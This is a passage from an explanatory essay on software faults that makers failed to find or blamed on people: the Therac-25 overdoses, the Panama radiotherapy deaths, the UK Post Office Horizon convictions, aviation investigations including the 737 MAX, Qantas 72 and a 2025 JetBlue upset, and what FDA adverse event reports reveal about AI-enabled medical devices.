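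One wrong explanation of an accident made the next more likely. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction after the Hamilton accident, but it suspected a switch that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. The turntable moves the right equipment into the beam. AECL redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report to the FDA, AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

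That December, a patient at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip. The staff looked for an explanation and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had added safety devices, and quoted the claim about five orders of magnitude.

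In March 1986 an operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again.

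Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL also said it knew of no other overexposures, although it had heard from both Hamilton and Yakima. The engineers suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. On 11 April it overdosed another patient, and both men later died.

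This time the operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and Hager repeated it until Malfunction 54 appeared. The malfunction depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the program failed to pick up corrections to the treatment settings. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager told him he had to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

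Ten months had passed since the first overdose. Once AECL knew what to type, it took at most a day or two to measure a dose of 25,000 rads. A normal single treatment is around 200 rads.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but there it looked like an electrical problem. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, and then the trouble stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students were triggering the fault by correcting their entries in unusual ways. Separate protective circuits in the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. AECL had left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, which is one reason Leveson and Turner object to giving "software error" as the whole cause.

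A different fault caused the second Yakima accident. During set-up, the program checked the turntable's position only if a certain number wasn't zero. It added one to that number on every pass but stored it in a single byte, which can't hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass the number went back to zero. The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

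Even now, only the last three Therac-25 accidents have a well-established software cause. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima, but Leveson and Turner say there is no way to determine which errors caused the first three accidents.

Better records might have helped show whether the software was at fault. In 1987, users of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine asked its maker, AECL, for a printed log of what the machine had done and for access to the source code. AECL's representative said that the computer lacked the memory for a log and that users could not have the code. He said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them.

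### How much a failed test should count

Failing to reproduce a fault is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the test had a good chance of triggering it. Engineers at Tyler who typed slowly could not have triggered the fault.

The counter at Yakima is a more interesting case, because a tester doing the right thing would still usually have missed it. Suppose the tester leaves the turntable in the wrong position and presses "set" at a random moment, so that each try has a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the fault. The probability of 100 tries without a failure is

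(255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68

Suppose also that the tester began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the fault existed. If it doesn't exist, all 100 tries are certain to go well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it exists is now

(0.5 × 0.68) / (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.40

A hundred clean tests have only reduced the probability from 50% to 40%. A thousand would reduce it to about 2%, so persistent testing can provide good evidence. But this tester already knew which button and which turntable position mattered. Someone who knew only that a patient had felt a burning sensation would have had to guess those too.

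When a test fails to reproduce a software fault, investigators can always blame the hardware. Leveson and Turner point out that without a record of the machine's internal state, nobody can tell whether a sensor sent the wrong signal, the program gave the wrong command or a part briefly stuck. AECL could not reproduce the supposed switch failure at Hamilton either, but it redesigned the switches rather than the software that had probably caused the overdose.

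### Panama's radiotherapy overdoses

Panama's National Oncology Institute used a program from the American company Multidata to calculate how long to leave a radiation beam on. The hospital's physicists discovered that the program was giving wrong treatment times, and a court later convicted two of them of manslaughter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts in May 2001 and published their findings in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

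Radiotherapists place metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. The program accepted up to four blocks, but one doctor wanted five. In August 2000 the physicists found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one, by tracing around the inner edges and then the outer edges. The program calculated about the right treatment time if they traced the two loops in opposite directions, but roughly double that if they traced both in the same direction. It gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked correct either way.

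In November 2000 doctors noticed that some patients had unusually long-lasting diarrhoea, and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong. They routinely checked that staff had copied the program's figures correctly, but not that the figures were right. They identified the problem only in March 2001, seven months after the change. By then 28 patients had received overdoses.

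An outside audit had also missed the problem. In February 2001, while the overdoses were still happening, auditors tested the program with an open beam and with a single block, and the doses were within 2.1% of the correct values. Nobody had told them about the shortcut. Even a test of the shortcut could have missed the problem. Borrás (2006) found in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* that the physicists had used it for 56 patients. For half of them, the physicists had traced the loops in opposite directions, and the average error was only 6%.

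The physicists, unlike the Therac-25's operators, could have caught the error without the maker's help, because a hand calculation would have shown that the treatment times were about twice as long as they should have been. Specialists from a Texas cancer center reproduced the error in April 2001 but could not fully explain it. The IAEA team then showed that tracing a double loop in the same direction produced the error even with one small block.

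On 14 June, two months after the Texas specialists had reproduced the error in Panama, Multidata (2001) announced that it could not duplicate the circumstances. It had used its current software, but the hospital's system was eight years old. The company cited Panamanian government reports that blamed human error, and said the manual clearly stated the limit on blocks and advised users to verify results.

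The manual included that limit and that advice, but the IAEA team found that it didn't explain how to trace the blocks or specifically warn against other methods. It even said the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or counterclockwise. FDA listed three contributing factors: the hospital's failure to verify its plans, how staff entered the blocks, and how the software interpreted them. The software could realistically have been designed to reject the double loop or display a warning, so these overdoses count as software-caused harm, even though a basic check at the hospital would also have prevented them.

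The staff faced punishment first. Panama's health ministry sanctioned 12 employees, dismissing two physicists and permanently barring them from the profession, according to AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees*. Prosecutors then charged three physicists with second-degree murder. Channel Insider reported that one prosecutor said they could be responsible for "introducing changes into the software", although they had changed how they entered the data, not the software. In November 2004 a court convicted two of them of involuntary manslaughter, sentenced them to four years in prison and acquitted the third, according to Baseline. A judge later replaced the prison terms with fines, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *The low cost of lives*, but that article lists the third physicist as convicted too. Borrás reports that 23 of the 28 patients had died by August 2005,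 at least 18 of them from the radiation.

Multidata began a recall in September 2001 but did not complete it until early 2003, according to *FDA Targets Device GMPs in Consent Decree* (Dickinson, 2003). In May 2003 a court order, agreed between the company and the FDA, barred it from making and distributing radiotherapy devices. Unlike the hospital, the FDA could inspect the company. It said Multidata had failed to identify the root cause of problems in its code, had no proper procedure for investigating complaints, and had not promptly reported possible deaths and injuries. The FDA had found serious deficiencies at every inspection since 1993, but access to the maker did not by itself prevent the accident. The FDA later warned that the company had kept making and distributing devices despite the order, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges docs not to use Multidata's radiation devices*.

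### The Post Office's Horizon system

The best-known case of people taking the blame for software involves Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office introduced it from 1999 in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Fujitsu supplied and operated it. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster liable for the shortfall. It also prosecuted hundreds of people for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought.

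Horizon had many faults. In 2015, for example, a screen at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, failed to close after someone confirmed a transfer of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the key recorded the transfer again, leaving a £24,000 discrepancy in the accounts. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar incidents over the previous five years, most of which had already been corrected.

A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could see only the branch's own transactions. Fujitsu had the detailed logs and a list of known errors. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office also falsely claimed for years that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

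Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, repeatedly called for help with shortfalls that came to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that he had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

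The subpostmasters made progress once they found each other. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, organised a campaign. With money from a litigation funder, 555 people sued the Post Office together. Their experts were able to study Fujitsu's error records and found the same kinds of fault in branch after branch. In December 2019, 20 years after the system's introduction, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so, and that the original version had not been remotely robust. The Post Office had settled the case for £57.75 million a few days earlier, but legal and funding costs took most of the money.

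The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. In 2024, after a television drama made the case famous, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more, and Scotland passed its own. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

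Individual appeals were taking too long, so Parliament cleared people as a group, and ministers accepted that the group might include some who had stolen money. The number of quashed convictions therefore doesn't measure the number of software errors. In many branches, it is probably too late to find out what caused the shortfall.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the section, partly because it thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable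 or resulted from wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

Many of the errors described so far were neither obvious nor the result of wrong data. A defendant also needs evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, which can be hard to get when the other side has it. Someone who has never seen the logs can't easily make a narrow request for them, and a court may refuse a broad one as a fishing expedition.

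The presumption was not the only cause of what happened. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to do so. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court tested the evidence against them.

There is a good case for keeping some presumption that computers work. Courts routinely use phone records, bank statements, emails and breathalyser readings, and most are accurate. If the prosecution had to prove each time that every computer involved had worked, trials would be slower and guilty people could escape on technical points. The old rule, section 69, was also easy to satisfy. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. If section 69 had still been in force, the Post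 Office could probably have met it with a statement from Fujitsu.

The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers suggested a compromise to the Ministry of Justice in 2020. A party relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, its security problems and how its operator manages changes. If the disclosure raised doubts, the party would have to prove the record reliable. This seems better than either rule because it puts the first burden on whoever has the logs. But disclosure would not reveal a fault that nobody had recorded, so it might not have helped a patient in the first Therac-25 cases.

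In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested leaving simple records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, out of any change. The presumption was still in force when the call for evidence closed that April.

### How common is this?

The Therac-25, Panama and Horizon cases are famous because the truth came out, so we can't use them to estimate how often it stays hidden. They do show that a software fault can remain after its maker has investigated, sometimes several times. We don't know how often, in other cases, a maker has failed to reproduce a reported fault and correctly concluded that there wasn't one.

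The Therac-25 and Post Office Horizon cases may be unusually bad. AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, left software out of its first safety analysis of the machine. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its own branch managers, which few companies have done. Someone who assumed that every maker behaved like this would overestimate the problem.

The cases that are discovered probably involve more visible harm than those that aren't. Radiation burns are hard to overlook, and Panama's overdoses were discovered within seven months, but too little radiation leaves no burn. According to Borrás, a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, treated 1,045 patients incorrectly from 1982 to 1990, mostly with too low a dose, because staff had not fully understood or tested their planning system. The cancer came back locally in 492 of them. Cancer can also come back after correct treatment, so each of these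 patients would have looked like an ordinary case.

To measure how often makers miss a fault, researchers would need a random sample of complaints that makers had closed without finding one. Independent engineers with access to the code and logs could then re-examine each complaint. The Swedish study of 37 incidents had no such check on the manufacturers' conclusions.

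## Aviation: what flight recorders and independent investigators change

An airliner records much of what its controls and computers do, and after a serious accident, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer study the recording. Hospitals rarely have such recordings or independent investigators. If software is rarely blamed because evidence is missing and its maker does the investigating, investigators should identify the cause correctly far more often in aviation. In the best-known cases, they did identify the software's part. But people still suspected the pilots first or directed the remedy at them, and investigators still needed the maker's help to examine the program.

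### What aviation has that hospitals mostly lack

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. The cockpit voice recorder captures sound, and the flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep 25 hours of them, and many aircraft record more than a thousand kinds. Crash investigators can therefore often tell whether the pilot or a computer moved a control, even if nobody survived. After the radiation overdoses at Tyler, by contrast, the hospital depended on an operator's exact memory of what she had typed.

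A flight recorder mostly stores the computers' inputs and outputs, not the steps in between, so it can show that a computer gave a bad command without showing why. Many logs of AI systems have the same limit. Data from aircraft in service can also expose a fault before it hurts anyone, as it did with a hidden failure in the Airbus A330neo, according to The Air Current.

Congress requires the NTSB, the US accident investigator, to determine the probable causes of accidents, and the agency publishes its findings. According to the NTSB, courts can't use its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to fight over the wording. Under international rules, the purpose of an inquiry is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry, and the countries of the aircraft's designer and manufacturer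 take part.

Accident investigators ask the airline, the manufacturer and the makers of individual parts for help, because few outsiders understand the equipment as well. But unlike most hospitals, they can watch a maker's tests, compare the results with the flight recorder data and write the conclusions themselves.

Pilots also have some protection if they report their own mistakes. NASA removes names from reports sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days generally avoids a fine or suspension by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although the agency can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't claim it.

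The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), in which regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers advised the FAA, explains that pilots' reports reveal what they intended and decided, which investigators often can't learn from any other source. But pilots write these reports from memory, and most are not trained observers.

Most events never get a full investigation. In 2002, Canada's Transportation Safety Board received reports of 1,812 accidents and 1,374 incidents. According to Johnson and Holloway's *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, the board filters these reports heavily and investigates the most serious events. The records of the others may be no better than a hospital's incident report.

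### Pilots surprised by automation

An automation surprise occurs when an aircraft's automatic flight system does something the crew didn't expect, or doesn't do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how these surprises develop, drawing on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors.

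An automation surprise begins with a gap between what the crew thinks the system will do and what it is set to do. A pilot may have selected the wrong mode, or the system may have changed mode by itself in response to a sensor reading. Crews generally notice the gap from the aircraft's behavior rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

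According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. The dose box that changed its units meets all three conditions.

Designers who heard about such cases sometimes replied that the system had "performed as designed", or blamed "erratic" human behavior. The first reply may well be true, as it was of the braking software at Warsaw. Woods and Sarter also reject "over-automation" as an explanation. They think the failure lies in the coordination between crew and machine. Such a failure is hard to record on a form that separates human and technical causes.

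*Flight deck automation issues* (Funk, 1999) compiled evidence on 92 possible problems with cockpit automation from experiments, surveys, accident and incident reports, and the views of pilots and other experts. The number shows how varied the concerns were, but not how often any of them led to harm.

The PARC/CAST working group came closer to measuring frequency. Its members reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports in detail. They also had summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had watched the crew. They found that pilots still sometimes confused automatic modes, made errors when programming the flight computer and relied too much on automation, 17 years after an FAA report had raised similar concerns. They also thought the complexity of modern cockpits sometimes caused pilots' errors. Woods and Sarter both belonged to the group, so its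 findings do not independently confirm theirs.

Observers record what happens on a flight whether or not anything goes wrong, so their records can show how often something happens across all the flights observed. They found, for example, that crews completed only one flight in ten as originally planned and entered in the flight computer, which nobody could learn from accident files.

The group credited automated systems with significantly improving safety. It also found that aviation relies on pilots to make up for the equipment's limitations. For instance, some of the holding patterns (loops that an aircraft flies while it waits) stored in flight computers are wrong, and airlines expect pilots to check them. When a pilot catches a wrong one, there is no accident to investigate, and the group noted that very few data sources record successes like this.

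### What accident reports name as causes

Human error has played a part in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, according to the research cited in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. Critics often take such figures as a sign that investigators stop once they find someone to blame. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, tested that claim on the NTSB's major reports from 1996 to 2004. Working separately, the two researchers classified every probable cause and contributing factor in 30 aviation reports. One of them got these results:

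| Type of cause | Share of all causes | Share of reports naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 42% | 70% |
| Organizations | 44% | 63% |
| Equipment | 12% | 37% |
| Other | 2% | 7% |

The other researcher's results were similar, but the percentages he gives for all causes add up to 108%, so at least one percentage must be wrong.

Both views fit the table. Individuals appear in 70% of the reports, consistent with the usual figure for human error, but make up only 42% of the causes because a report can name several causes. Holloway and Johnson conclude that the NTSB doesn't simply stop at naming an individual, though nine of the 30 aviation reports named individuals and no organization.

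Software was not one of their nine original categories. A badly designed program would probably count as "design", which they grouped with broken parts and manufacturing faults under "equipment", so we can't tell how much of the 12% involved software. Some of the errors they attributed to individuals may also have started with a confusing display.

Canadian reports cited human error more often. In the 27 reports that Johnson and Holloway examined, one researcher classed 31 of 53 probable causes as human error, and the other 33 of 44. Each found only two probable causes in aircraft design. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, a later paper by Johnson and Holloway, attributes the difference between the two countries partly to the kinds of accident. The Canadian reports covered more small private aircraft, which have less advanced technology and involve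 fewer organizations.

One of those Canadian reports concerns an error much like the nurse's. In 2002 a pilot entered the wrong take-off speed into an airliner's flight computer, and neither pilot noticed. They raised the nose about 25 knots too early, and the tail struck the runway. The board's list of causes and contributing factors includes the wrong entry, the early call to raise the nose, the early response to that call, and a distorted radio signal that later made the autopilot pitch the aircraft up. The list doesn't cover whether the computer could have flagged the speed.

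Investigators may lack the skills or the evidence to pursue such questions. Johnson and Holloway mention a shortage of people trained in software forensics. The PARC/CAST group found that investigators' usual practices are not designed to diagnose interactions between parts of the aviation system, or the underlying factors that contribute to accidents. US Air Force accident reports also often neglected how software had made a situation worse. An obvious remedy is to put a software expert on every inquiry and a section on software in every report.

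In *Software contributions to aircraft adverse events* (2013), Favarò, Jackson and colleagues studied five accidents and incidents in which software played a part. They found that software could meet its requirements and still endanger an aircraft, that bad sensor readings could trigger dormant defects, and that features meant to reduce one risk could cause accidents in unusual conditions. Five cases chosen because they involved software can't show how common these problems are, but all three findings fit the Boeing 737 MAX, which first crashed in 2018.

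### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

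Boeing first designed MCAS to tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second measurement, of the force on the aircraft in a tight turn, also passed a threshold. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it didn't need the second measurement, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot tilted the tail back and the sensor still read too high, MCAS started again five seconds later, and it could do this repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

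Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB later found that Boeing had tested this by moving the tail in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause the movement. That failure would also set off several alarms. A US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

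On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a used sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair company had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read 21 degrees too high. During that night's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. The crew eventually cut power to the tail's electric motor and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

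The crew had never heard of MCAS, so they couldn't have named it in the maintenance log. The captain reported the disagreeing readings and a warning light, but not the shaking column or that the crew had switched off the motor. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the systems listed in the log and returned the aircraft to service.

A second software problem hid the bad sensor. The aircraft should have displayed an alert when its two angle sensors disagreed, but Boeing had mistakenly made the alert work only for airlines that bought an optional display. Boeing had discovered this in 2017 and planned to fix it in a later update. With a working alert, the mechanics might have checked the sensor.

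The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Divers found the flight data recorder three days after the crash. It held data from 19 flights, including the one the night before the crash, and showed nose-down commands that the pilots had not given. On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing warned airlines that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. With the Therac-25, nobody reproduced the software fault until ten months after the first overdose.

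But the immediate remedy was directed at the pilots. Boeing reminded them of an existing procedure for a tail motor that won't stop, and the FAA made the instructions mandatory. When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings, Boeing stressed that the previous crew had followed the procedure and that the findings did not state whether the crew of Flight 610 had. The pilots were being used as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, even though Boeing already knew about the software.

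Boeing's position had some merit, because the previous crew had saved the aircraft despite the same bad sensor. But in December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In November, a MAX captain had used NASA's reporting system to call the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the comment drew public attention only after another crash.

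That crash happened on 10 March 2019, minutes after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. An angle sensor failed and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, as the instructions required. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to adjust the tail by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, and within days regulators around the world had grounded the MAX.

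Some people still blamed the crews. At a hearing in May, US congressman Sam Graves argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both emergencies.

The investigators weighed the causes differently. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manuals, the miscalibrated part, the incomplete log and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named repeated MCAS activations as the most probable cause and put little weight on the crew. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the crew's handling of the engines and tail had also contributed. France's investigators also wanted more attention paid to the crew. The Ethiopians thought the sensor had an electrical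 fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had hit it.

Neither the Ethiopian nor the US side was fully disinterested, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is one of the largest US exporters. But because both had the same recorder data, neither disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, and they argued only about how much the crew's response mattered. By contrast, the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases had to fight for years just to establish that the software had done anything wrong.

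MCAS did what its designers had specified, but a safer design was possible. Boeing's new version compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and always leaves pilots able to overcome it by pulling back. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down twice, a few minutes apart. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured. The flight recorder allowed the Australian Transport Safety Bureau to trace the problem from one computer to another. Without it, investigators might have blamed turbulence.

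The A330 has three units that supply its flight computers with data such as altitude and angle of attack. One of them had begun sending brief bursts of wrong values. Investigators concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. For example, a computer that read the aircraft's altitude as an angle of attack would get about 50 degrees, which is far too steep for an airliner in cruise.

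To guard against such errors, the flight computers ignored sudden jumps in the angle readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked unless another false reading arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers could then accept that reading as real and push the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

The investigators never found out what made the data unit go wrong. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, electrical interference and a high-energy particle from space, but the evidence wasn't good enough to settle on any of them. Tests of the unit didn't reproduce the failure, which is hardly surprising. Investigators knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation. If the failure struck all units at random, an engineer who ran one for a whole year would have a chance of seeing it of about

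8,760 × 3 / 128,000,000 ≈ 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. The true chance may have been higher for the Qantas unit, because two of the three failures happened in it.

Airbus made the aircraft safer without knowing what had triggered the false readings. It changed the flight computers' program so that the same pattern of readings could no longer push the nose down. A hospital could also add a check for absurd doses without knowing why a pump occasionally produces one, but it would first need a record showing that the pump had done so.

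### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose while cruising in clear, smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet of altitude, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes NTSB records.

JetBlue first treated the event as a hardware problem. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a service report in which the airline identified the second ELAC as the cause, based on recorder data. Mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its test. If the inquiry had ended there, the record would have shown a hardware fault that mechanics had fixed.

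The NTSB opened a formal investigation the day after the event. Investigators sent the ELACs to their maker, Thales, in France, and watched the company examine them. Airbus reviewed the flight control system's design and identified the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". It announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act, and European and US regulators made the action mandatory the same day. Regulators feared that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command from the pilots, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Most of the about 6,000 affected aircraft only needed to go back to an earlier software version, which took a few hours.

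Going from replacing one computer to changing the software on thousands of aircraft therefore took about four weeks. That is a good result for a system with recorders and independent investigators. But Airbus itself identified the concern about the software, so the speed also depended on a manufacturer willing to look for a fault in its own design and announce it.

The NTSB has not named a cause, and its account in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) described the inquiry as ongoing. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from France's BEA, describes a pitch-down of four or five seconds that probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

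Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus see this as evidence against the solar explanation. They allege that JetBlue knew about a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court or investigator has confirmed that. Both explanations could be true, because radiation might corrupt a value that the software then mishandles during a switchover. Corrupted data may leave no damage for an engineer to find, so the NTSB, like the Australian investigators, may be able to explain how the aircraft responded but not what triggered the response.

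## AI-enabled medical devices: what the reports can and cannot show

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical device that contains machine learning or other AI software. About three-quarters are for radiology, such as programs that look for tumours on scans. Others monitor blood glucose or heart rhythm, or guide surgeons' instruments. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices. These devices have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so researchers mostly study the same adverse event reports and recalls as for any other device. They can learn from these records that something went wrong while a device containing AI was in use, but they can seldom tell whether the AI was responsible. They learn almost nothing about errors that become visible only across many patients.

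### Counting the reports

Among the millions of device reports that the FDA received from 2010 to 2023, Babic and colleagues found only 943 reports about 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products account for 63% of these reports: a bioMérieux instrument that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319 reports) and DarioHealth's glucose monitor (275).

Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in their own table, which sorts the reports into 20 product codes, the four largest codes contain only 776 reports, or 82%. A device normally has one main code, so four devices could hardly account for 98%. The comparison with devices without AI may be unreliable too. Even at 82%, most of the reports concern a few products, so they provide little information about medical AI in general.

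The number of reports about a product doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Babic and colleagues point out that a product may have many reports because its maker is more diligent about reporting. They found only two reports for a system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, but in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a quite different total. It found 489 adverse events for 691 devices, and 655 of the devices had none. The researchers matched reports to devices by FDA authorization number, which many reports lack.

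The total also depends on what counts as AI. The FDA's list of AI devices is incomplete, and manufacturers often don't explain what the AI in a product does. In one search of reports up to October 2021, a single device that earlier lists had described as AI returned 11,848 results, more than 12 times the total that Babic and colleagues found. The researchers left it out because they could not confirm that it used machine learning.

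### Whether the AI was involved

A report about an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with its AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2024) reviewed 429 reports and classified 25.2% as possibly related to AI and another 34.5% as having too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from near zero, if none of these reports were related to AI, to about 60%, if all of them were.

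A narrower set of 266 reports, filed from January 2015 to October 2021, covers 25 devices confirmed by reviewers to use machine learning. The reviewers classed 82% of the events as problems with getting data into the device, 11% as problems within the device, and 7% as problems with how people used it. The 82% figure is weak evidence that bad data causes most medical AI failures, because one mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 events (69%) and its problems were largely mechanical. For example, the arm that holds the X-ray equipment moved without a command, or a scan stopped halfway. The reviewers counted these as data problems because the machine didn't capture an image.

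Without that machine, only 82 events remain. If all 184 of its events were data problems, as nearly all seem to have been, data problems fall from 82% to about 41% of the total, and problems within the device rise from 11% to about 34%.

Use problems were rare, but they hurt patients in 10 of 18 cases (56%), compared with 33 of 248 (13%) for device problems. Use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to do harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The mammography machine doesn't explain this difference, since only about 11% of the other device problems hurt anyone.

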